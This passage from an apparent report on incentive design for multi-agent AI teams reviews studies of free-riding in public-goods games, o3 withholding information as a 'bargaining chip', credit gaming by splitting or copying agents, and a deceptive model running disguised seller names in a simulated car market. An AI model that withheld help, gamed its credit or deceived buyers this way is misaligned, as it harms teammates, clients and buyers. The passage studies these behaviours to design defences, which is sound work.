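An agent could also raise its score without adding anything useful. If the planner tells the coder to begin its reply with "Plan 7 received", deleting the plan makes that reply much less likely. If such a phrase appeared by chance, training could reinforce it. Dr. MAMR's accuracy gains suggest that this did little harm in the experiments, but accuracy alone can't show whether some of the added influence came from useless phrases like this.

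One possible fix is to count influence as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. An idle agent would then escape blame for failures, so agents might learn to keep quiet on hard questions.

### When agents have separate payoffs

The ReMA agents shared one reward, so neither could gain at the other's expense. Hired agents usually have their own payoffs. Economists study free-riding in that situation with the public-goods game, in which each player decides how much to give to a common pool.

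In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a language model play a 15-round game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. With all seven in one group, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it gives. Each agent therefore earns most by giving nothing, but if they all do so, they end up with 20 tokens each instead of the 32 they would get if they all gave everything.

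Before each round, the agents also chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions had 20 extra tokens, and could spend one to give another member a token or take three away. The instructions gave the agents no goal.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Agents giving 5 or less |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
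| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and all five contributed less than the other four models. People contributed 18.3 on average in the human experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff where no sanctions existed.

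The results don't establish that reasoning itself causes free-riding. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and they differ from the others in much more than reasoning. Within o3-mini, more effort went with higher average contributions. (The figures for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini come from one run each, and the others from five.)

*The Memory Curse* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with and without reasoning. In a public-goods game, the length of the remembered history affected the model's reward more than reasoning did. As that length grew from 1 to 80, reward fell from 1.43 to 1.04 without reasoning and from 1.36 to 1.02 with it. The largest gap between the two modes was 0.14, at a length of 10, and at a length of 3 the model earned slightly more with reasoning.

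### What newer models do

Tests of newer models don't support a general rule that reasoning makes agents selfish. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including public-goods games and the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting but both do badly if both defect. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4%. Which company made a model was a better predictor of cooperation than the model's reasoning ability. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% to 40% of the time with or without extended thinking, and turning it on lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate only from 28.5% to 26.5%.

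Comparisons between the large and small models are less reliable. The large models played each setting once, against fixed strategies, while most of the small models also played one another. A model that returns cooperation will look less cooperative when it meets more defectors.

A high average cooperation rate can also hide free-riding at the end of a job. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of ten, but it never cooperated in the last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

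Small changes to a prompt can affect cooperation as much as the choice of model. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models. Reversing the order of the two listed actions lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3 14B. Asking Qwen3 8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. A client should therefore test the exact model and prompt it plans to use, and test them again after an upgrade.

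### Withholding help that costs nothing

In a public-goods game, an agent gains by withholding its contribution. Yadav and colleagues removed that motive in a game where ten copies of the same model exchange information. The agents start with 100 different pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task needs four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what, and agents keep the pieces they send. A simple program that always asks, sends and submits completes 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 132, o3 completed 34 and GPT-4.1 mini completed 12.

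Unwillingness and incompetence can both lower these totals. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues had software send every necessary request, so the models only had to answer requests and submit finished tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose to 99% of the possible total, while o3 stayed at 15%. About 39% of o3's private notes explicitly mentioned withholding or bargaining, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Claude Sonnet 4 wrote any such notes.

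The test is harder to interpret for o3-mini. Automatic requests should make the game easier, but its score fell from 50% to 17% of the possible total. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, compared with 95% in the ordinary game. Withholding information from others doesn't explain these missed submissions, and only 0.1% of its notes contained language about withholding. The large number of requests may have distracted it.

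### Help that nobody sees

An agent can also fail to help because it never learns during training that helping increases its reward. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards built a small grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. Each agent earns a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn a further 1 once both doors are open. To get the shared reward, the first agent must put the key down after using it. The second agent finds the key on the floor and can't tell whether anyone left it there, so they call the key a hidden gift. Similarly, in a software team, a planning agent might release its lock on a shared file without the coding agent ever knowing that the file had been locked.

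Malenfant and Richards trained small neural networks on this task with nine algorithms, including VDN, QMIX and COMA. With all nine, the agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Putting the key down earns nothing unless the other agent has already learned to pick it up and open its door. Early in training, the other agent has rarely learned this, so an agent has little reason to put the key down.

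Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help. Ordinary policy gradients, the simplest method, improved when agents were told their own last action, but QMIX, COMA and another specialised method didn't. Success still varied a lot, though it varied less when Malenfant and Richards added a term to the update that accounts for how the agent's own learning affects the shared reward.

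Keeping the key saves no effort, so penalising idleness wouldn't solve this problem. Communication might solve it. Language-model agents could announce that they had left the key, but these networks had no way to do so.

### Comparing the remedies

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to their game. The first was an instruction to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks immediately. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, while each task was worth $10,000. The third hid each agent's earnings from the others. The table shows the average number of tasks completed.

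| Model | Ordinary game | Instructions | Payment for sharing | Hidden earnings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |

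Instructions are the best first choice, since they cost nothing and helped every model. Payment worked much better than instructions for o3, as expected of a model that withholds. But GPT-5 mini, which was also classed as withholding in the automatic-request test, gained more from instructions. The instructions told agents to share and explained how to play, so they may have corrected both withholding and poor play.

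The payment is larger than it looks. A task needs four pieces, so sharing could cost up to 40% of what the task earns. Senders are also paid for information that nobody requested, and some models began to send it. The software ignored duplicates, which capped the total at 900 deliveries, or $900,000. At o3's improved rate, the tasks earned $1 million. The money came from outside the team, so the scheme avoids the balanced budget that causes the problem in Holmstrom's theorem. But a real client would have to supply that money. Paying only for pieces that end up in a finished task would cost less.

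The test of hidden earnings also removed system messages and the agents' memory of their own private notes, so it is unclear which change helped GPT-4.1 mini or hurt Claude Sonnet 4.

Sanctions have a weaker record. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, every model gave out more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. The agents chose whether to join the group with sanctions, so it's unclear whether sanctions raised contributions or attracted agents that were already generous. Bin Tareaf tested the effect directly by running a four-player game with and without punishment. The option to punish significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with usable results, by up to 53% of the endowment. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent the most on punishment. All the models tested were fairly small and open-weight, so stronger ones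 might punish more sensibly.

Instructions also depend on what an agent's owner wants. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three newer small models to write strategies for a public-goods game, either for the good of the group or for the agent's own benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies contributed 68% of the time when written for the group and 8% when written for the agent. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and 39% and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

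Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of higher-earning users. In groups of four, 40% of users ended up with the group-minded instruction, and the groups achieved 65% of the possible gain from cooperation. In groups of 64, 11% did, and the groups achieved 4% of the possible gain. The game doubles each contribution and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back half of what it gives in a group of four but about 3% in a group of 64.

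## Stopping agents from splitting or copying themselves

An owner whose agent does its full share of the work can still cheat by entering that work under several names, which is called false-name manipulation. When credit is split equally, this always increases the owner's total share. When credit is based on contributions, the result depends on the rule and on how the owner arranges the names, even though two testers with the abilities of one add no more than one.

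The tester's owner can split the tester into two halves that are useless apart, for instance by giving one name the test data and the other the software that runs the tests. Or the owner can register a redundant copy, so that either tester can do all the testing. The full team scores 100 in both cases. The table shows the owner's total from all its names.

| Rule | One tester | Two halves | Two copies |
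|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 50 | 50 |
| Leave-one-out | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Shapley | 13.3 | 18.3 | 8.3 |
| Banzhaf | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Banzhaf, rescaled to total 100 | 12.8 | 13.9 | 11.9 |

Leave-one-out credit doubles after the split because removing either half lowers the team's score by 30 points. After the copying, removing either copy doesn't change the score, so the credit falls to zero.

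The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order of arrival, changes in the same directions, but by less. If the tester splits into two halves, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds everything, so the tester in effect arrives with its later half. If it copies itself, the first copy to arrive adds everything, so the tester in effect arrives earlier. The tester's work complements the coder's, adding nothing before the coder arrives and 20 or 30 points afterwards. Splitting therefore increases the tester's credit by making it in effect arrive later.

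When agents can substitute for each other, an agent gets more credit for arriving early. Suppose two agents can each do a whole 100-point job alone. If one registers a copy of itself, one of its two names comes first in two thirds of the orders, so its total share rises from 50 to 66.7. If it instead split itself into two halves, its total share would fall from 50 to 33.3.

Splitting can help the whole team. The tester's owner wouldn't spend 15 points on running the tests for a Shapley share of 13.3, but it would for the 18.3 it gets by splitting. The team then scores 100 instead of 70, and the planner and the coder receive 17.5 and 64.2 instead of 15 and 55. But if the owner would have run the tests anyway, splitting only takes five points from its teammates, and they can split too.

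### Why exact Shapley shares are never safe

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, prove that no client can fix this while still paying exact Shapley shares. They write about people who sell training data, but the argument covers any kind of contributor. No payment rule can do both of the following for every possible job:

- pay each registered name exactly its Shapley value
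- guarantee that no owner gains by replacing one name with several.

One example is enough to prove this. Suppose a job succeeds only if A and B both take part. Each has a Shapley value of one half. A then splits into two names, and the job now succeeds only if both of them and B take part. Each of the three names has a Shapley value of one third, so A's owner receives two thirds instead of one half. A rule that pays exact Shapley values must pay these amounts, so it can't remove the gain.

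The example uses only two of the Shapley value's properties. Any rule that pays out the whole reward and treats interchangeable names equally must also give each name half the reward before the split and a third after it. A client therefore has to give up one of those properties or find out which names belong to the same agent.

The example also gives a formula for the gain. If a job needs all n of its agents and one of them splits into k names, its share rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). Its pay is multiplied by

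nk / (n + k − 1)

which is more than 1 whenever n and k are both at least 2. For a 100-point job that needs all three of its agents, the numbers are as follows.

| Names | Owner's total | Added by the last name |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 33.3 | – |
| 2 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 66.7 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 71.4 | 4.8 |

Each extra name adds less to the owner's earnings than the one before, so any fixed cost per name eventually stops the splitting. If a name costs 8 points, the owner stops at three. To prevent even the first split, a name would have to cost at least 16.7 points, half of what an honest agent earns. A client that can't tell honest names from extra ones would have to charge everybody that fee. An owner can also spread a one-time setup cost over many jobs. If a name costs 170 points to set up and works on a hundred such jobs, it costs 1.7 points per job, and the owner earns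 the most by running nine names.

### How much copying can earn

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what an agent earns by copying itself when agents' work overlaps. The paper assumes that the game is submodular, meaning that an agent never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group contained in it. It also assumes that a copy adds nothing to a group that already contains the original or another copy.

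Under these conditions, registering a first copy never lowers an owner's total Shapley value. With n agents before the copying, agent i's total changes by

sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / (n + 1)! ] × (n − 1 − 2|S|) × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The middle factor is positive for groups containing fewer than half of the other agents and negative for groups containing more than half. The proof pairs each small group with a large group that contains it and has a weight of the same size but opposite sign. Agent i adds at least as much to the small group as to the large one, so no pair can contribute a loss.

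Further copies never lower the total either, though each adds less than the last. The total approaches v({i}), the value the agent would produce alone. If two agents can each do the whole job, this limit is the full 100 points.

In Han and colleagues' worked example, an agent in a team of three adds 3 points when it works alone, an average of 2 when it joins one other agent, and 1 when it joins both of the others. The table extends the example to more copies.

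| Names | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Very many | near 3 | near 0 | 0 |

An owner's total Banzhaf value stays the same when the owner adds one copy of an agent, then falls towards zero as the owner adds more. Slightly altering the copies to avoid detection helps little. If no altered copy adds more than a small amount ε to a group that already contains another copy, the alterations earn the owner at most ε per name.

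The Banzhaf value protects better against copying than the Shapley value because it pays out less in total. In the job that either of two agents can do alone, a copy leaves the copier's Banzhaf total at 50 and cuts its honest rival's from 50 to 25. If the client rescales the payments to add up to 100, the copier gets 66.7, exactly as under the Shapley value. Burnat and Davidson warn of this in general terms, and all the Banzhaf results in their experiments are unscaled.

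### Grouping copies before dividing the reward

Their own defence changes what the rule counts as a contributor. The defence works with the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value or any other semivalue, which is a rule that averages marginal contributions using weights that depend only on the size of the group joined. It has four steps.

1. Compare all the submissions and link any two that the evidence suggests are the same. The evidence could be matching files, similar content or records of where the material came from.
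2. Treat every set of linked submissions as one cluster, and replace it with a standard version, so that ten copies of an item don't count ten times.
3. Calculate the value of each cluster as if the clusters were the agents.
4. Divide each cluster's value among the names in it.

If the tester registers an identical copy, the client groups the two, values them together at 13.3 and pays each name about 6.7, so the owner gains nothing. Burnat and Davidson prove that this holds exactly if the manipulation leaves the clusters and their standard versions unchanged, and if the last step gives an owner the same total share of each cluster no matter how many names the owner uses.

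The last condition is easy to violate. Suppose the client groups the two agents that can each do the whole job, since their work looks the same, and divides the 100 points equally among the names in the group. An agent that registers under two names again gets 66.7 points. It is safer to divide the points in proportion to the number of distinct original items each name supplied, provided the client can determine who supplied each item first.

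To test the defence, Burnat and Davidson simulated a market with eight sellers of training data, each owning 60 examples. The score was the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the data. One seller cheated. Burnat and Davidson divided its total pay by what it would have earned honestly, so a result of 1 means that cheating did not change its pay. The figures are averages over 50 simulations.

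| Attack | Shapley | Banzhaf | Shapley, grouped by similarity | Shapley, grouped by true owner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Split into three, nothing copied | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Grouping by similarity removed the entire 74% gain from copying. It did not reduce the gain from splitting, because the three names held different examples and comparing their content could not link them. The last column shows the best case, in which the client already knows who owns each name. A real client would need evidence of ownership, such as shared payment details or verified identities.

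### When grouping backfires

Linking honest sellers by mistake was much worse than missing a copy. Burnat and Davidson added errors to perfect ownership records and divided each cluster's value equally among the names in it. When they removed 40% of the correct links, the gain from near-copies rose only from 0.96 to 1.13. When they added 40% of the possible false links between different sellers, it rose to 2.46, well above the 1.71 the attacker earned with no defence. When a cluster contains several owners, the one with the most names gets the largest share. At a false-link rate of 20%, dividing the value by original items rather than by names lowered the gain from 1.80 to 1.38.

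A similarity threshold can miss copies if it is too high and link honest sellers if it is too low. On a set of news articles, near-copies earned the attacker 1.72 times its honest pay without a defence. A threshold of 0.90 or lower reduced this to 1.00, but at 0.95 and above the software missed many of the copies, and the attacker earned 1.78 times its honest pay. On STL-10, a set of photographs, the attack gained nothing without a defence, but a threshold of 0.65 or lower linked so many honest sellers that the attacker's pay doubled.

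Burnat and Davidson offer a way to choose the threshold in advance. It uses how similar honest sellers' items are to each other and how similar a typical near-copy is to its original. For STL-10, they predicted a safe range of 0.78 to 1.00 before running the attack, and every threshold they tried from 0.80 upwards worked. However, the prediction depends on knowing what kind of near-copy to expect, and their attackers followed fixed recipes instead of looking for the threshold's weak points.

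The method would probably be harder to apply to agents than to data. Two honest testers that run on the same language model may well write nearly identical reports, especially when there is nothing wrong with the code, so similar reports are weak evidence that two testers have the same owner.

### Shell companies

There is a cleaner answer to pure splits for training data. The usual way to pay owners of whole datasets is to treat each dataset as a single agent and calculate its Shapley value. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an owner can often earn more under this method by dividing its data among subsidiaries, which the paper calls a shell company attack.

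Suppose a model's score rises by 60 points with the first unit of data, by 30 with the second and by 10 with the third. One owner has one unit and another has two. The larger owner adds 90 points if it joins first and 40 if it joins second, so its Shapley value averages these to 65. If it puts its two units in separate companies, there are three identical contributors who split the 100 points equally, and the owner collects 66.7.

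This is a case where splitting pays although the data overlap, because each unit is useful by itself. What matters then is how quickly the returns fall. Lee and colleagues prove that, for data drawn at random from one source, splitting pays on average if the expected score U(s) from s units satisfies

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0

The larger owner benefits from splitting when each extra unit adds less than the last, but the decline slows down. Here, the gains fall by 30 and then by 20. If the gains were 40, 40 and 20 instead, the larger owner would get 70 with one company and 66.7 with two, so it would do better not to split. Gains along a learning curve often shrink at a slowing rate, which may be why pure splits were profitable in the simulated market.

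The remedy is to calculate a Shapley value for each unit and pay each owner the sum for its units. The larger owner then receives 66.7 however many companies it sets up. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the only method that keeps suitable versions of the four Shapley properties and makes an owner's pay independent of how the others group their data.

They tried both methods on an image generator trained with 30 logos from each of four brands. When they divided Google's and Sprite's logos into sets of 20 and 10 for each brand, the usual method raised those two brands' shares of the royalties. For images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone", it credited Google and Sprite each with more than Vodafone. With the new method, the shares barely changed.

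The remedy works because a client can count pictures and an owner can't cut one picture into two useful ones, but a tester's work has no such smallest unit. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that copying also remains a problem, since an owner can duplicate its most valuable units or somebody else's. The Banzhaf value and leave-one-out credit discourage owners from copying themselves, but they don't deter outsiders who contribute only copies. If one agent can do a 100-point job alone and a stranger submits a copy of its work, the Banzhaf value gives each of them 50 points.

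### The balloon search

In 2009, the US defence research agency DARPA placed ten red weather balloons around the country and challenged teams to locate them all for prize money. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won in 8 hours and 52 minutes. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) describes the scheme the team had used to recruit almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours.

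The team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The finder received $2,000, the finder's recruiter $1,000, that person's recruiter $500, and so on up the chain. This gave everyone a reason to look for balloons and to tell their friends.

A finder could cheat by recruiting a fake person and reporting the balloon under that name. The fake would collect $2,000 as finder and the real person $1,000 as recruiter, for a total of $3,000. Two fakes would bring $3,500, and a long enough chain of them would take nearly all of the $4,000. Each fake would halve the payments to the real recruiters further up the chain. Pickard and colleagues found no sign of a successful attack in their data, and suggest that the contest may have ended before people noticed the opportunity, a protection that a permanent marketplace wouldn't have.

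Later researchers looked for payment schemes that remove the incentive to use fake identities. *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2013) describes a scheme that pays most of the money to the agent who finds the answer and the agent who directly recruited the finder. However many identities an agent uses, only one can collect the direct recruiter's bonus, and that bonus shrinks as the chain gets longer. The scheme deters fake identities only on average, because an agent who knows how the network turned out, and so knows that nobody else has the answer, can still gain by using them.

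Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism*, wanted protection that holds whatever people know. They show that one check is enough: replacing any person in a chain with two must never raise the combined payment for that position. Their solution pays the person at position j in a chain of n people

(1 − α)^(j − 1) × α^(n − j) × δ

where δ is the budget and α is a number below one half. With a budget of $4,000 and α = 0.4, the payments are as follows.

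| People in the chain | First recruiter | Second recruiter | Finder | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | – | – | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 2 | $1,600 | – | $2,400 | $4,000 |
| 3 | $640 | $960 | $1,440 | $3,040 |

A finder with one recruiter earns $2,400. If it adds a fake identity, it collects $960 and $1,440, still $2,400 in total. Adding more fake identities would lower its total.

The drawback of this protection is that a finder earns less in a longer chain. Tang and Zhang (2023) prove in *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* that the finder's reward can never rise with the length of the chain in any scheme that resists fakes and pays everyone in the chain. This gives finders a reason to hide their recruiters when they can contact the organiser directly. A finder at the end of a chain of three could claim that nobody recruited it and collect $4,000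 instead of $1,440. The MIT scheme didn't have this weakness, because it always paid the finder $2,000.

Several people can also pose as one. The three people in the last row would have $960 more to share if they reported as a single person. Both papers prove that no scheme that pays everyone in the chain can prevent both this and fake names. To deter fake names, a scheme must pay one person at least the total for the two positions that could replace theirs. Applying this rule twice shows that one person's pay must be at least the total for three positions, with the middle one counted twice. To deter mergers, one person's pay must be no more than the total for the same three positions, each counted once. Both conditions can hold only if the middle position earns nothing, which leaves recruiters in the middle with no reason to pass the message on.

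### One model running many sellers

With language models, a single owner can run many convincing names at once. *Agent Bazaar* simulates a used-car market where Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) had 12 sellers list cars for 12 buyers over 50 rounds. One deceptive model ran several of the sellers. It offered only poor cars, advertised them as better ones, and wrote in a different style under each name so that the listings didn't look related. (It also replaced any name whose reputation fell too low.)

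Extra names make such a seller more likely to be seen. Each buyer saw five listings picked at random. If every seller has one listing, a buyer has a 42% chance of seeing a given seller and an 84% chance of seeing at least one of three given sellers.

With Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4 as buyers, the fraudulent sellers took less than 5% of revenue when they held three of the 12 names, and between 10% and 17% when they held nine. Buyers avoided most of the bad cars even when three quarters of the sellers were fake. But they also bought less of everything, and bids fell from about ten to six per round, so honest sellers lost business too.

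Karten and colleagues then told Gemini buyers to check whether each price suited the claimed quality and whether the seller's reputation fitted the description, and to look for patterns across listings. With six fake names, these checks cut the fraudulent share of revenue by about 30% without reducing trade much. They also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a buyer. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, but it still bought 11% of the fraudulent offers. During training it accepted only 17% to 33% of the honest offers.

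These buyers learned to recognise bad offers, not to detect that several sellers had the same owner. The experiment also can't show how much common ownership mattered, because every added fake replaced an honest seller and Karten and colleagues didn't compare the results with a market containing the same number of independent cheats.

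## Paying for honest reports when no answer key exists

De Clippel and colleagues' impartial rules make it safe to report honestly, but they don't reward careful reports. To reward care, a client needs something to compare the reports with. Companies that pay many people online for small tasks such as labelling images (crowdsourcing) have the same problem, because checking every label would take as long as doing the work themselves.

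When no answer key exists, a peer prediction scheme can pay each rater according to how its reports relate to other raters' reports on the same items.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest version, output agreement, pays two raters when they give the same answer. This discourages expert answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a rater who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but does better to write "lynx", because the other rater will probably write that too.

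It can also discourage looking at all. Suppose a client has a large number of code files, of which 80% are good and 20% are faulty. Two testers check each file separately, and each is right 90% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if a match pays 1 point, honest testers earn

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

points per file on average. If both always say "good" without opening the file, they earn 1.00.

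A tester whose partner is honest still does slightly better by being honest, since always saying "good" would match the partner only 74% of the time. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium as long as the effort of checking a file is equivalent to losing less than 0.08 points. If 95% of the files were good, honesty would no longer be an equilibrium, because always saying "good" would match an honest partner 86% of the time.

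### Subtracting agreement on different items

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove the reward for agreeing blindly. They subtract the rate at which the two raters' reports match on different items:

score = matches on the same item − matches on different items

Each honest tester says "good" 74% of the time, so reports from two honest testers on different files match with probability 0.74² + 0.26² = 0.615. The table shows how several pairs of raters would score.

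| What both raters do | Same item | Different items | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check and report honestly | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.205 |
| Always say "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Say "good" at random, 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Check, then report the opposite | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.205 |

(A formula printed in the paper gives half the honest score because it omits a factor of two, which doesn't affect the argument.)

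The client can scale the payments to cover the cost of checking. If checking a file costs a tester 10 cents, a full point must be worth at least 49 cents. A point must be worth more when faults are rarer. If 99% of the files were good, the honest score would fall from 0.205 to 0.013, so a point would have to be worth about 16 times as much.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. The proof requires yes-or-no answers, items that look alike in advance, and raters who do no worse than chance when they try. The raters' mistakes must be independent given the true answer. Each rater must also have rated some items that their partner has not, and must not know who that partner is. Raters who can see one another's reports can copy them, as some evaluators on the Bittensor network do.

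The client also needs enough jointly rated items if it can't assume that raters are usually right. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, look for payments under which distorting reports never helps a rater, however the two raters' observations are related. They prove that no useful payment of this kind exists for three or fewer jointly rated items. With four or five yes-or-no items, there is exactly one, apart from changes of scale. It uses the determinant of the table of how often each pair of reports occurs, and this determinant is zero when the reports are unrelated. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies the same measure to language models. But Aznag and colleagues assume that each rater uses the same strategy on every item and bases each report only on the observation the client wants.

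### Agreeing on something irrelevant

Real raters can see other things about an item, such as a file's name. Suppose both testers, without opening any files, say "good" whenever the name begins with a letter from A to M, as half the names do. They always agree on the same file and agree half the time on different files, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than twice the honest score.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that this weakness is general. For any scheme that relies only on the raters' reports and doesn't need to know in advance how their observations are related, there are situations in which all the raters earn more by reporting an irrelevant feature that is easy to observe than by doing the work. This can happen because the scheme has no way to check which shared signal the reports are based on.

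They propose having a trusted evaluator check some items. Dasgupta and Ghosh had rejected random checks as too wasteful, but they may be less wasteful than they seem, as in the tester example. Suppose checking a file takes a tester effort worth 0.025 points, and the trusted evaluator is always right. If the client compares reports with the evaluator's answers and again subtracts agreement on different files, an honest tester scores 0.256 per spot-checked file, and one who goes by the file name scores 0. The client then needs to spot-check only about 10% of the files and can pay a flat amount for the rest.

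Using peer prediction on the other files makes this worse, because the testers could still earn 0.5 on each of those by following the file name. The client would have to check at least 58% of the files before honest reporting paid both testers more. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under mild conditions, flat pay never needs more spot checks than any of the general-purpose peer-prediction schemes they knew of. The comparison assumes that the client wants to rule out coordination. If the client only wants honesty to be one possible equilibrium, peer prediction may need no spot checks.

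### Predicting what others will say

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published the original peer-prediction method in 2005. The client uses one rater's report to calculate the probability that another rater will say "good", then pays the first rater according to how accurate that forecast is. To calculate the probability, the client has to know how common good items are and how accurate the raters are.

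In the example, a tester that finds a fault should expect its partner to say "good" 35% of the time, and a tester that finds none should expect 88%. If the payment is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast, a tester that finds a fault earns 0.77 on average for reporting it and 0.49 for hiding it. But honest testers average 0.86, while two testers that always say "good" earn 0.99 each.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't require the client to know those probabilities. Each rater gives its own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. A rater earns more if its answer is more common than the group predicted, and also if its own prediction was accurate.

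If a file is faulty, about 90% of a large group of testers would say "faulty". Those who found the fault would expect 65% of the others to say so, and those who missed it would expect 12%. The average prediction is therefore 60%, so "faulty" is surprisingly common and the testers who reported it are rewarded. The original version of this method needs a large group, but later versions work with as few as three raters. As Lehmann notes, the original also has dishonest equilibria that reward agents at least as much as honesty does.

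### The Halloween experiment

When a scheme has several equilibria, it is hard to predict what people will do. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled experiment on this question in *Trick or Treat*. They recruited 1,988 players for 861 games through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

In each round, the players in a group visited the same house and each secretly received one sweet. Half the houses gave out M&M's 20% of the time, the other half 70% of the time, and all gave out gummy bears otherwise. Each player then told a clown which sweet they had received, and the clown paid them an amount that depended on everyone's claims. The players couldn't talk to one another, but they could see a summary of the group's claims in earlier rounds.

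The experimenters tried four group payment rules, all variants of the original peer-prediction method. Groups of three played under the rules in the first two rows below, and groups of four played under the other two.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay for coordinating | Games that ended coordinated | Games that ended honest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Matching pays, M&M's most | $0.91 | $1.50 | 46% | about 5% |
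| Matching pays the same for both sweets | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% | under 4% |
| Only a 3–1 split is stable | $0.90 | $1.50 for three, $0.90 for one | under 5% | 0% |
| Unanimous claims pay little | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | 0% |

In the first two rows, the coordinated groups all claimed the same sweet whatever they had received. They chose M&M's when those paid most. When both sweets paid the same, they chose gummy bears, which were slightly more common. The rules in the last two rows mostly prevented this coordination, but no group settled on honesty. Under the rule that favoured a 3–1 split, players in another 11% of games appeared to settle into making random claims.

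The experimenters also had people play alone for a flat $0.90 a round. Two thirds of them told the truth throughout the game, compared with only about 15% under the rule that paid most for M&M's and 20% under the rule that favoured a 3–1 split.

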